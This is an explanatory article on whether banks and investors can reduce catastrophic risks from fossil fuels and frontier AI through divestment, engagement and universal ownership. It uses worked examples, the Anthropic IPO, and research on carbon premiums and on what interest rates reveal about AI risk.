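# Can banks and investors reduce catastrophic risk? Finance as a lever on fossil fuels and frontier AI

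## What does it mean to use finance as a lever on catastrophic risk?

Banks, pension funds and asset managers supply much of the money that companies run on. Using finance as a lever on catastrophic risk means pressing these financiers to change what a dangerous company does, by refusing it money or by voting their shares in it. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm to a large share of humanity or of the world economy, up to human extinction. Kemp, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Financing Our Final Hour*, put the lower end at the death of 10 to 25 per cent of the world's population, and give nuclear war and catastrophic climate change as examples.

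Finance is an appealing lever partly because there are few companies to target. Kemp and colleagues trace 71 per cent of industrial greenhouse gas emissions since 1988 to 100 companies, and find that fewer than 30 private companies are behind the upkeep and development of nuclear weapons. The first figure somewhat overstates the potential of finance, because the 100 include large state producers such as Saudi Aramco, over which private investors have little influence.

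### Costs that fall on others

An externality is a cost that a company's activity imposes on others and that the company does not pay. The standard example is pollution. Suppose a power station spends $50 to produce a unit of electricity and sells it for $60, while its smoke does $40 of damage to other people's health and property. Society as a whole loses $30 on each unit, but the owner has a reason to continue because he makes $10. The economist Helbling (2017) explains in *Externalities*, written for the International Monetary Fund, that a polluter who considers only private costs produces too much.

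The classic remedy comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed a tax equal to the harm. With a $40 tax the station loses $30 a unit, so the owner must clean it up or close it. Economists call this internalising the externality. In 1960 Ronald Coase suggested another remedy, in which the polluter and the people affected strike a bargain. Helbling says this requires clear property rights, low negotiating costs, and both sides knowing the same important facts. Climate change meets none of these conditions. Nobody owns the atmosphere, and the people harmed live in every country.

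Catastrophic risks are a particularly awkward kind of externality because the harm may never happen. An activity with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of destroying $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, has an expected loss of $100 billion a year, but in nearly every year nothing happens. If the disaster happens, a company worth $50 billion can lose only $50 billion, since the law does not normally let creditors pursue shareholders for the rest. Campaigners turn to finance largely because governments have not taxed the harm. They hope that lenders and shareholders will charge for it instead, or refuse to fund the activity.

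### Where a company's money comes from

A company can fund itself with debt, equity or retained profit. Debt is borrowed money. It comes as loans, usually from banks, or as bonds, which are tradable promises to repay a fixed sum with interest. Equity is money raised by selling shares in the company, which give the buyer a claim on future profits and usually a vote. Retained profit is money the company has earned and not paid out. A company that can cover its spending from retained profit does not need any outside financier's consent.

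Whether a financier's decision affects a company depends on the market where it is made. In the primary market, the company raises new money through loans, new bonds, private funding rounds or an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. In the secondary market, investors trade existing shares and bonds among themselves, and the company receives nothing.

Anthropic's IPO shows both. In November 2026 Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude AI models, announced that it had closed an IPO of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for which buyers paid about $93.5 billion. According to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026), about $91.6 billion of that went to the company, which raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately at the same price. The remaining $2 billion or so went to existing shareholders who sold some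 of their shares. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reported that the shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17. Someone who bought at that price paid another investor, and none of the extra $14.17 reached Anthropic. A pension fund would therefore have withheld new money from the company by refusing to buy at $83, but not by buying and then selling a week later.

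Private companies raise equity too, and savers may not know that they are supplying it. The Business and Human Rights Centre's 2026 briefing, *Saving for the future or threatening the future*, identifies at least 182 pension funds with money in companies whose generative AI has current or possible military uses. Much of this kind of money goes through venture capital funds. Pension funds and other large investors supply nearly all of a venture fund's money, but its manager, who usually contributes less than 5 per cent, picks the companies. A pension fund that invests this way holds no shares in the companies itself, so it cannot vote or use tools such as shareholder proposals.

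### What money costs

The cost of capital is the yearly return a company must offer to raise money from lenders and shareholders. Financiers measure small changes in this cost in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

A hypothetical mining company needs $1 billion for a new coal mine. It borrows half at 6 per cent and raises half from shareholders who expect 10 per cent, so its cost of capital, leaving tax aside, is 8 per cent, or $80 million a year. If the company expects the mine to return 8.3 per cent, it will build. But if many financiers refuse to fund the mine and the rest ask for half a percentage point more, the cost of capital rises by 50 basis points to 8.5 per cent, or $85 million a year, and the mine is no longer worth building. A mine that returns 15 per cent would still go ahead. A higher cost of capital therefore stops the projects that were barely worth doing, which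 are not always the most harmful ones.

Actual differences in borrowing costs can be much smaller than 50 basis points. *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013) cites a study by Goss and Roberts of 3,996 loans to American companies. Firms with social responsibility concerns paid 7 to 18 basis points more than firms that were more responsible. On the mining company's $500 million loan, that is $350,000 to $900,000 a year. Its overall cost of capital would rise to 8.09 per cent at most, and the company would still build even the marginal mine. But Goss and Roberts measured what lenders charged in the ordinary course of business, and an organised refusal to lend could have a larger effect.

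### Withdrawing money and using ownership

A financier can try to change a company in two basic ways. The first is to withdraw. Investors do this through divestment, which means selling or refusing to hold the shares or bonds of a company or industry. Banks do it through exit policies, which are written rules that limit or end their finance for an activity such as coal mining. A bank can also decline to arrange a share sale. The SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, urged Goldman Sachs, one of the banks behind the Anthropic IPO, to postpone the offering.

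The other approach is engagement, in which shareholders keep their shares and use votes, resolutions and meetings to change the company. The same group lists proposals it has filed at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on its *Artificial Intelligence* page. It asks the companies to disclose what their AI products earn. These proposals concern investors' returns rather than catastrophe, but the process would be the same for a proposal about safety.

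Selling a company's shares conflicts with using them to press it for change, because the seller gives up the vote, often to a buyer who cares less about the harm. Investors who rule out selling can still make requests, but they have little to threaten the company with.

### From South Africa to fossil fuels

Some investors have shunned alcohol, gambling and arms companies since the 1970s, according to Ansar and colleagues, but later movements took the campaign against apartheid South Africa as their model. In 1980 Protestant and Roman Catholic churches pledged to pull $250 million out of banks with ties to the country, and in 1986 and 1987 Harvard and Columbia sold shares in companies operating there. Health organisations divested from tobacco in the 1980s, Harvard had sold nearly $58 million of tobacco holdings by 1990, and several American public pension funds began to sell in the mid-1990s.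 Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions also pressed investors, and since 2013 the Don't Bank on the Bomb campaign has published reports on who funds the makers of nuclear weapons. The Commons Library reports that Greenpeace was pressing insurers to leave fossil fuels in the early 1990s. The present fossil fuel divestment movement began with students at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania in 2011, and grew after the writer Bill McKibben cited the anti-apartheid campaign as the precedent in a 2012 article. Archbishop Desmond Tutu drew the same parallel in an article quoted in Waging Nonviolence's *Divestment helped to end apartheid in South Africa* (2014). Kemp and colleagues report that by 2022 some 1,508 institutions, together worth $40.43 trillion, had pledged to divest from fossil fuels. That sum is the institutions' total assets, not the amount they sold, and some of the pledges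 cover only coal.

### Six tactics

Kemp and colleagues ask whether the same methods could work on other global risks: engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, advanced AI and even asteroids. Their own work contributed to the University of Cambridge's decision to divest from fossil fuels, so they are not detached observers. They sort investors' options into six tactics, from least to most confrontational.

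| Tactic | What the investor does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Contest | Votes a sizeable holding and files resolutions to steer the company from within | The company can survive without the harmful activity |
| Protest | Uses a holding as small as one share to speak out at annual meetings, or sues the directors | The company can change, and publicity or a lawsuit may move it |
| Request | Asks governments for rules that would bind the company | The industry is too weak politically to block them |
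| Divest | Sells, reduces or freezes its holdings | The company cannot or will not change |
| Reinvest | Puts money into alternatives that lower the risk, such as renewable energy | The old company would not change, or as a standing practice |
| Acquest | Buys all or part of the company in order to change its business or shut it down | Other tactics are failing and the investor can afford it |

Kemp and colleagues argue that an investor should stay and try contest and protest if these can be expected to change the company within a reasonable time, such as five to ten years. If not, the investor should move on to the other four. Much depends on how central the harmful activity is to the business. Many arms manufacturers could give up their nuclear contracts and keep operating, whereas a large oil company would have very little business left without oil. Kemp and colleagues also say that the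 leverage lies in the primary market, when the company is raising new money.

They add that campaigns work best when they are well organised and have an identifiable villain, a better alternative to fund, and investors with real influence over the target. They draw these conditions from past campaigns and other researchers' work, but one of their own cases fits badly. They regard Don't Bank on the Bomb as a success, even though nuclear weapons have no profitable alternative to invest in.

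They gave a mixed verdict on AI and found that nobody had yet tried a campaign. That is no longer true. In 2026 a coalition that includes Stop Funding Billionaires and Americans for Financial Reform launched a petition, Action Network's *STOP Funding All AI IPOs & NO AI Bailouts*, which asks banks and institutional investors to boycott the Anthropic IPO and pause all investment in AI and data centres. Demonstrators gathered outside the Nasdaq exchange on the day trading began. Their reasons ranged from pensions and hospital staffing to surveillance, climate and the unknown risks of the technology (Hendrix, 2026, *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say*). This mix of concerns affects what a campaign can ask for. Someone who fears a stock market bubble would be content if pension funds stayed out, even if other investors funded the same AI systems.

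### The four-step test

When Kemp and colleagues call the nuclear weapons campaign successful, their evidence is that 24 institutions, including the Norwegian state's pension fund, have barred investment in the companies that make the weapons. Whether there are fewer warheads as a result is a separate matter. For withdrawn money to reduce a catastrophic risk, four things have to happen in turn:

1. The financiers act on their pledge.
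2. Other money does not replace theirs.
3. The company changes what it does.
4. Total harm falls.

A campaign can stall at any of these points. Many investors never sell. Ansar and colleagues found that over three decades only about 80 organisations and funds, out of more than 1,000 that might have, substantially divested from tobacco shares. When investors do sell, Ansar and colleagues expect neutral investors to buy the holdings quickly, some of them glad of a discount.

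If financing does become scarce, the mining company may still pay for its mine out of retained profits, or accept more expensive financing because the mine is profitable enough. If it sells the mine under pressure, the buyer may be a private firm that campaigners can't influence and that digs the same coal. This is called leakage, and it can make the seller's record much cleaner without reducing the carbon dioxide that reaches the atmosphere. Even if the mine closes permanently, a competitor may raise its output to fill the gap.

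Each step depends on the one before, so the chance that a campaign reduces total harm is the product of the chances at each step. If a campaign had an even chance at each of the four steps, given success at the earlier ones, its overall chance would be one in sixteen. The figures are only illustrative, but they show why a long list of pledges is weak evidence that a danger has shrunk.

Many campaigners would answer that they never meant to cut off companies' funding. Kemp and colleagues say the usual aim is to turn a company into a pariah so that governments can regulate it more easily. Such a campaign can fail at the first two steps and still succeed at the last two, because a law can close the mine no matter who finances it.

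## Why would an investor care about harm that falls on everyone else?

The four-step test begins with financiers who act, and some do so on moral grounds, as the churches did over South Africa. But pension fund trustees look after other people's savings, so they usually want a financial reason before they turn down a profitable investment. Universal ownership theory offers one.

A universal owner is an investor whose holdings are spread across the whole economy. Gosling (2024), in *Universal Owners and Climate Change*, traces the idea to a 1996 book by Monks and Minow. Hawley and Williams, who developed the idea in 2000, argued that such an investor loses money whenever the whole economy does badly, and so has a reason to influence economic conditions as well as adapt to them. The legal scholar Madison Condon gives the example of an investor who owns shares in both oil companies and food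 companies. Suppose cutting emissions costs the oil companies $10 billion and saves the food companies $15 billion in lost harvests. An investor who owns 1 per cent of both gains $50 million overall, while someone who owns only the oil shares loses money.

The argument relies entirely on investors' self-interest, and some large investors have accepted it. *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023) reports that the head of Japan's government pension fund said in 2017 that the fund's returns depended mainly on the whole market, and that it would hire social and environmental experts to try to improve those returns.

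Diversification normally protects investors because one company's bad year hardly matters to someone who owns shares in thousands. It does little when all of their investments lose value at once. Ellen Quigley, one of Kemp's co-authors, argues in *Universal Ownership in Practice* (2020) that pension funds, insurers and endowments cannot diversify away from threats such as climate change and pandemics, and can reduce them only by changing the real economy. Kemp and colleagues extend the argument to catastrophic risks in general. They cite a simulation in which diversified portfolios could hedge against less than half of climate risk.

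### A worked example

A hypothetical AI company worth $1 trillion is considering a project that would add $300 billion to its value. The project has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would destroy half of a world stock market worth $150 trillion, including half of the company's own value. The disaster would cost the world's shareholders $75 trillion, so their expected loss is $750 billion.

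| Who | Gain from the project | Expected loss from the disaster | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own shareholders | $300 billion | $6.5 billion | +$293.5 billion |
| All the world's shareholders together | $300 billion | $750 billion | −$450 billion |
| An investor with 0.5 per cent of everything | $1.5 billion | $3.75 billion | −$2.25 billion |

A founder whose wealth is all in the company would go ahead with the project. The universal owner would want to stop it, even though it owns part of the company and would share in the profit.

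A universal owner, however, has a financial reason to oppose the project only if the chance of disaster exceeds 0.4 per cent, the point at which the expected loss equals $300 billion. At 0.3 per cent the investor would expect to gain $375 million and should favour the project, although a disaster on that scale would probably kill a great many people. The calculation leaves out their lives, wages and homes.

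### Owners and the managers they hire

Savers and pension funds often hold their shares through asset managers. The largest managers of index funds, which copy a market index instead of picking shares, are BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. If the investor in the example pays its manager 0.05 per cent a year on a $750 billion portfolio, the manager earns $375 million a year. An expected loss of $2.25 billion for the investor reduces those fees by only about $1.1 million a year.

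Suppose a campaign against the project would cost $20 million and raise the chance of stopping it by one percentage point. The campaign would be worth $22.5 million to the investor, slightly more than it costs, but it would protect only about $11,000 a year in fees for the manager. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argue more generally that index fund managers spend too little on supervising companies and defer too readily to executives, because the managers keep a tiny fraction of any value their supervision adds.

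Each owner also has a reason to leave the work to others. The same campaign would be worth $4.5 billion to all the world's shareholders together, but a fund with 0.01 per cent of the market would gain only $450,000 and would not pay for it alone. The fund would do better to let a larger one pay, since it would get the same protection for free. Investors can share the costs through joint campaigns such as Climate Action 100+, which presses the heaviest emitters to change.

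A manager may also run funds whose interests conflict. Tallarita examined the 20 largest holders of Exxon Mobil among the index funds run by the three big managers. He estimated that many of them would lose money from a climate measure that hurt oil companies but benefited the overall market. A manager who supported the measure would help some clients at the expense of others.

These objections apply most strongly to managers. *Universal Ownership in the Anthropocene* (Quigley 2019) distinguishes universal owners from the firms that provide services to them. In the example, the pension fund has about 2,000 times as much at stake as its manager. If anyone has a financial reason to oppose the project, the fund does, and it could write an instruction to do so into the manager's contract.

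### Harm that never reaches the portfolio

Even a determined universal owner bears only part of the damage. Tallarita points out that index funds own large companies, so they do not bear losses that fall on consumers and small firms. They also hold relatively little in poorer countries, so a flood that ruins millions of farmers in Bangladesh may barely affect their portfolios. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52 per cent of the world's people and 15 per cent of its output, but supply only 8 per cent of the revenues of companies in BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds.

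Harm in the distant future counts for even less, because investors discount the future, valuing a dollar in ten years at less than a dollar today. Tallarita says most experts would discount climate damage at 1 to 3 per cent a year, while the stock market's rate is 7 per cent or more. He imagines a fund with a 1 per cent share of the world economy that could prevent $1 trillion of climate damage in the year 2150. Discounting at 2 per cent, the fund would pay up to $809 million in 2023 to do so, but at 7 per cent it would pay no more than $2 million. In a 2015 speech at Lloyd's of London, Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, called this kind of problem the "tragedy of the horizon". The worst effects of climate change will arrive after the period that today's financiers and officials plan for, so they have little direct reason to prevent them.

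Both objections are weaker for a catastrophe that is close and worldwide. A dollar of damage ten years away is worth 82 cents today at a discount rate of 2 per cent and 51 cents at 7 per cent, a much smaller gap than in Tallarita's example. An engineered pandemic or an AI disaster could also hit rich countries as hard as poor ones. Kemp and colleagues argue that many universities, churches and endowments were founded to last forever, so they should not fund something that could end them. Not every long-term investor follows this principle. Norway's oil fund exists to build wealth for future generations, yet most of the money paid into it comes from oil and gas.

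A universal owner may still lack the votes to change what a company does. Tallarita studied the 253 oil, gas and coal companies in a broad world share index. By weight, two-thirds of the group are companies in which insiders own more than 5 per cent of the shares. Outside the United States, Canada and Britain, 94 per cent are companies in which insiders own more than 20 per cent. Index funds can vote against those insiders, but they will often lose.

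The financial columnist Matt Levine responded to an early draft of Tallarita's article by arguing that if governments won't fight climate change, BlackRock will probably do something anyway. Tallarita agrees that private action has a place, but worries that people who rely on index funds to address climate change will be less willing to accept laws that raise their energy bills. He offers this as a possibility and does not measure it. His evidence that investors' incentives are weak is much stronger than his evidence that investor action does harm.

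### Is it legal to put the whole portfolio first?

Trustees and asset managers have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the interests of the people whose money they manage. Critics say this duty prevents them from giving up returns for the good of the world. Proponents of universal ownership theory reply that preventing a catastrophe protects returns. Gosling says courts and scholars generally accept that the duty applies to the whole portfolio, so an investor may accept a loss on one holding to benefit the rest. The law is less settled on how far an investor may go to reduce risks to the entire market.

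He proposes two tests. Reducing the harm must have a credible link to better returns for the portfolio, after allowing for risk, and the investor must plausibly be able to achieve the reduction. He finds that the popular goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C may not pass either test, because the costs might exceed the benefits to shareholders and investors have very little influence over the climate. But he thinks runaway warming would be bad enough to justify more modest action, such as pressing companies and governments for realistic changes. Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, also doubts that diversified investors would gain overall, given the practical obstacles.

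Much of this disagreement depends on how bad one expects the damage to be. In a lecture described in ECGI's *The battle for investor influence* (2025), Condon questioned the financial models that predict this damage. If the models leave out the worst outcomes, a goal that looks too expensive may be well worth paying for. The AI project in the worked example passes Gosling's first test as long as the chance of disaster is above 0.4 per cent. It is much less certain that an investor with half a per cent of the shares could stop the project.

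### Why catastrophe is harder than pollution

A court can make a factory pay for polluting a river. But in a catastrophe, limited liability caps shareholders' losses at the value of their shares, which can make a terrible gamble attractive to them.

Suppose a company whose shares are worth $50 billion is considering a product with a 99 per cent chance of adding $5 billion to their value and a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage and bankrupting the company. The expected damage is $100 billion, so society should reject the product. But the shareholders have an expected gain of $4.95 billion and an expected loss of only $0.5 billion, which makes it a good bet for them. It would be just as good if the damage were ten times larger, because they can lose only what their shares are worth.

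Lenders tend to be more cautious than shareholders because they do not share in the profits. A bank that lends this company $10 billion for a year at 6 per cent earns $600 million however well the product sells. If the company goes bankrupt and the bank recovers nothing, it loses the loan and the interest. To make up for that 1 per cent chance of bankruptcy, the bank would have to charge about 7.07 per cent, or 107 basis points more. This is one reason to expect more from banks than from shareholders.

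But the extra interest is only $107 million, which the company will happily pay for a product worth more than $4 billion to its shareholders. The bank is also charging only for its own possible loss, so it would ask for the same 107 basis points if the risk of bankruptcy came from launching an unpopular phone. Laws that make lenders liable for the damage could change that.

### A bet that nobody can collect

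If the disaster were human extinction, even the bank's modest caution would disappear. A bank that fears one borrower will default can lend to another, but switching borrowers wouldn't protect it from extinction, because every loan would go unpaid. It therefore has no financial reason to charge the company causing the danger more than it charges a bakery.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, put the point mathematically. In standard financial theory the price of an asset is

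price = E[M × Y]

where Y is what the asset pays in each possible future, M is how much investors today value a dollar in that future, and E means the average over all futures, weighted by their probability. Nobody values a dollar after humanity has died out, so M is zero in those futures and they drop out of the sum. A contract that paid $1 million upon extinction would be worth nothing, whether the chance was one in a million or one in two.

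Comparing the prices of two assets doesn't reveal the danger either. Suppose a bond will pay $100 in ten years and a share in an AI company will pay $150. If investors come to believe there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction before then, the bond's price falls from $100 to $90 and the share's from $150 to $135, ignoring interest. The share is still worth one and a half times as much as the bond. A high price for an AI company therefore doesn't show that investors think its technology is safe.

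Someone who fears extinction can still bet that other investors will come to fear it too. If they do, interest rates should rise and bond prices should fall, and anyone who has bet against bonds can profit while there is still time to spend the money. The bet pays only if the fear spreads well before the disaster, so it won't pay if the catastrophe comes without warning.

### What interest rates reveal about AI

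The reason rates should rise comes from Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. People who expect to be dead soon have little reason to save. People who expect to be very rich soon have little reason either. In both cases there is less money to lend, and borrowers must pay more for it. In a plain-language essay, Chow and colleagues summarise this with a standard formula:

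r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, after inflation, and g is the economy's growth rate. ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they will not live to see it, and σ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption over time. With ρ at 1 per cent and σ at 1, growth of 2 per cent gives a real rate of 3 per cent. If AI raised growth to 30 per cent, the real rate would be 31 per cent.

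Actual rates have been nowhere near that. The real rate on 30-year American government bonds was 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022. It had reached 2.75 per cent by 31 March 2026, Halperin said in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). That was the highest in at least 20 years, but he still concluded that markets did not expect explosive growth within the next couple of decades.

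This is good evidence about explosive growth but much weaker evidence about extinction. In the formula, a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year, which amounts to 26 per cent over 30 years, adds only about one percentage point to the real rate. The 30-year rate rose by more than that between 2022 and 2026, and Halperin attributes the recent rise in rates mainly to central banks fighting inflation. Ordinary movements in rates could therefore hide an extinction risk of this size.

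Economists also have little evidence that fear of extinction moves interest rates. Chow and colleagues searched for studies and found essentially none, so they rely on research into individuals' risk of death. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Fear of a disaster that leaves survivors can instead push rates down, because people save more to prepare for it. If investors feared both kinds of disaster, rates might stay roughly the same.

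Later work suggests that even rapid growth might not raise interest rates. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the economist Caleb Maresca modelled an economy in which people differ in what they own and earn. In the model, growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent and the interest rate on safe assets falls almost to zero. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca had predicted that rates would rise as people raced to build up wealth before advanced AI arrived. If reasonable models give opposite results, low rates are less reassuring.

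Andrews and Farboodi studied bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term American government bonds fell, by more than 10 basis points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In the simplest model, this means an average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points.

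An extreme outcome could be extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, call these "doom" and "bliss" and show that asset prices cannot be used to tell them apart, because a dollar is worthless to investors in both. It would be odd if faster progress in AI had convinced investors that both were less likely, and Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations. AI may enrich wealthy households that save a lot and want safe assets, or it may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. We cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

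A universal owner therefore cannot estimate the chance of disaster from the bond market. It would have to use scientists' estimates or the companies' own disclosures, such as Anthropic's prospectus. In the worked example, the companies' shareholders have $293.5 billion at stake in the answer.

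## Does selling a company's shares make its money more expensive?

An investor who thinks a company is too dangerous to own, for financial or moral reasons, can sell its shares. The sale takes no money from the company, so it can hurt the company only indirectly, by lowering the share price. A lower share price raises the return the company must offer investors when it next needs money. Economists disagree about whether that increase is ever large enough to matter.

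### From a lower price to a higher cost of capital

*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) explains how divestment can lower a company's share price. Suppose 100 equally rich investors each own 1 per cent of the mining company from the earlier example, and 20 of them sell on principle. The other 80 must now hold 1.25 per cent each. If the mine floods, each of them loses a quarter more than before, so they will buy the extra shares only at a lower price.

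Suppose also that investors expect each share to pay $10 a year indefinitely. At a price of $100, they earn 10 per cent a year. If the price falls to $95, a new buyer earns 10.5 per cent, and anyone buying newly issued shares will want the same return. The company then has to sell a larger stake in itself to raise the same sum for a new mine. A company that pays for its mines out of retained profit avoids this cost, although a low share price may still bother managers who are partly paid in shares.

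In this model, a polluter cleans up when doing so costs it less than paying more for capital. Heinkel and colleagues estimated that green investors would need to control more than 20 per cent of all invested money before any polluter found cleaning up worthwhile. Green investors controlled at most 10 per cent at the time.

### A formula for the effect

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, reach a much more pessimistic answer. They divide the stock market into "dirty" shares, which some investors refuse to hold, and "clean" shares, which everyone will hold. They then compare a market in which nobody objects to dirty shares with one in which some investors do. The extra yearly return that dirty shares must offer over clean ones is approximately

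extra return = MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

| Term | Meaning | Their value |
|---|---|---|
| MRP | Market risk premium, the extra yearly return investors expect from shares over safe assets | 6% |
| V | Dirty shares as a fraction of the stock market's value | 27% |
| γ | Fraction of wealth belonging to investors who refuse dirty shares | 2% |
| ρ | Correlation between the returns on dirty and clean shares, where 1 means they move in lockstep and 0 means they are unrelated | 0.93 |

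The term γ/(1 − γ) compares the wealth of the investors who sell with the wealth of those who must buy. If the sellers hold 2 per cent of all investors' wealth, the buyers have about 49 dollars for every dollar that leaves. The last term, 1 − ρ², is the fraction of the variation in dirty shares' returns that clean shares do not match, which is only 13.5 per cent at a correlation of 0.93. Because the two groups of shares are close substitutes, ordinary investors will swap clean shares for dirty ones in return for a very small discount.

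Berk and van Binsbergen multiply the four terms and get 0.44 basis points. If the mining company had to pay all of that on the $500 million it raises from shareholders, the cost would be $22,000 a year.

Their estimate of γ is the share of mutual fund money in funds that screen companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) grounds. Industry groups put this share as high as 33 per cent, which would raise the effect to 10.6 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen also tried a narrower definition of dirty shares, counting only those that no socially conscious mutual fund held. That reduced V to 18 per cent and the correlation to 0.8, and the effect came to 0.79 basis points.

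The next table applies the formula to other cases, keeping V at 27 per cent and the risk premium at 6 per cent. The results are in basis points, and the approximation becomes less accurate as more investors divest.

| Wealth that divests | Correlation 0.93 | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 6.5 | 14 |
| 30% | 9 | 25 | 52 |
| 50% | 22 | 58 | 122 |
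| 80% | 88 | 233 | 486 |

The effect grows faster than the number of divesters, because each new one adds to the shares for sale and leaves fewer people to buy them. The mining company would cancel its mine if its overall cost of capital rose by 30 basis points. Half of its money comes from shareholders, so they would have to demand 60 basis points more. At a correlation of 0.93, investors with about 73 per cent of all wealth would have to divest to cause that rise. Berk and van Binsbergen say a significant effect would need more than 80 per cent, which they consider unrealistic.

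A small industry's shares are easier for the remaining investors to absorb, which limits what campaigners can gain by choosing one whose shares behave differently from the rest of the market. If an industry made up 1 per cent of the market and had a correlation of 0.5 with everything else, the formula would give a rise in its cost of capital of only 2 basis points when 30 per cent of wealth divested. A fuller version of the formula, which also allows for volatility, would give about 8 basis points if the industry's shares were twice as volatile as the market.

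### Do prices move more than the formula predicts?

Berk and van Binsbergen tested their prediction on the FTSE4Good US, an index of socially responsible American companies tracked by the largest social index fund, Vanguard's. In data from 2002 to 2021, they found that a company's share price rose by 24 basis points when it joined the index, a change they could not distinguish from zero. Even a real rise of that size would barely alter the cost of capital, because it is a one-time change in price, spread over many years of shareholders' returns.

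This is weak evidence about large campaigns, however. The Vanguard fund held $12 billion in 2021, or 0.024 per cent of a $50 trillion stock market, and a fund that small is unlikely to move prices much.

Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2024), in *Sustainable Investing*, tested the formula with a different model and got almost the same answer, 0.49 basis points. But they warn against concluding that divestment never works. With half of all wealth divesting, their model gives 24 basis points. They also show that investors can make an industry's money more expensive without anyone selling all their shares. If every investor mildly disliked coal, all would pay less for coal shares, and there would be no indifferent buyers to keep the price up.

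Research on how share prices respond to buying and selling poses a larger challenge. In textbook models, investors who care only about returns buy a share as soon as it becomes slightly cheap, so sales hardly affect its price. *A Demand System Approach to Asset Pricing* (Koijen and Yogo, 2019) estimated investors' demand from the holdings of large institutions and found it much less responsive to price than these models assume. Many funds follow an index or a fixed mandate, so they don't buy more of a share when its price falls. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) estimated that an extra dollar invested in the stock market raises its total value by about $5.

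That multiplier is for money entering or leaving the whole market. Divesters usually move their money from one company's shares to another's, and estimates for single companies are lower, often around one for one. Suppose the mining company's share price falls by 1 per cent for every 1 per cent of its shares that investors sell. If holders of 2 per cent sell, the price falls from $100 to $98 and the return that shareholders demand rises by 20 basis points, from 10 to 10.2 per cent. This is about 45 times the increase the formula gives. Holders of about 6 per cent of the shares could stop the mine by selling, compared with 73 per cent under the formula.

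The index test can't show which figure is more accurate, because even with a one-for-one response the Vanguard fund would have moved prices by only two or three basis points, far too little for Berk and van Binsbergen to detect. The lower figure of 6 per cent also depends on the price staying down until the company next issues shares. If bargain hunters push the price back up within a few months, the company can wait until then to issue them.

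### The dispute over the carbon premium

Researchers have also looked for signs that high-emission companies already pay more for capital. Bolton and Kacperczyk, in *Do Investors Care about Carbon Risk?* (2019), found that American companies with higher or faster-growing total carbon dioxide emissions earned higher stock returns than otherwise similar companies. Their *Global Pricing of Carbon-Transition Risk* (2022) found the same pattern among 14,400 companies in 77 countries. They interpret this "carbon premium" as compensation that investors demand for the risk that climate policy will hurt these companies. If they are right, high emitters face a higher cost of capital.

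Other economists have questioned the data. In *Are Carbon Emissions Associated with Stock Returns?* (2024), Aswani, Raghunandan and Rajgopal found a link between emissions and returns only where a data vendor had estimated a company's emissions, not where the company had disclosed them. Bolton and Kacperczyk had reported a link for disclosed emissions too, but Aswani and colleagues say it disappears under the more common ways of sorting companies into industries. The link also disappears when they divide emissions by sales. Bolton and Kacperczyk reply that total emissions are the right measure of the risk.

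Another problem is that investors learn a company's emissions only long after they occur. Companies that sell more usually emit more, so a study that matches this year's emissions with this year's returns may just be finding that companies with good sales have rising share prices. Zhang (2025), in *Carbon Returns across the Globe*, allowed for the delay and found that high emitters had lower returns than low emitters in the United States, and that there was no significant difference worldwide.

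Even a genuine premium in past returns might be unrelated to the cost of capital, because share prices also rise when profits beat investors' expectations. Atilgan, Edmans and colleagues found in a 2024 working paper, which they summarised for CEPR (a network of economists), that 30 to 50 per cent of the premium arose around companies' quarterly profit announcements. Much of the premium therefore came from unexpectedly good profits, which make it easier for a company to raise money.

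Successful divestment can also look like failure in this kind of data. When the price of the $100 share falls to $95, its owner collects $10 and loses $5, a return of 5 per cent that year. The higher return of 10.5 per cent comes later. Pastor and colleagues think something similar happened between 2012 and 2020, when shares in American companies with good environmental ratings from the research firm MSCI outperformed those with poor ratings. Public concern about climate change grew unexpectedly during those years, and the advantage disappears once they remove the effect of that growth.

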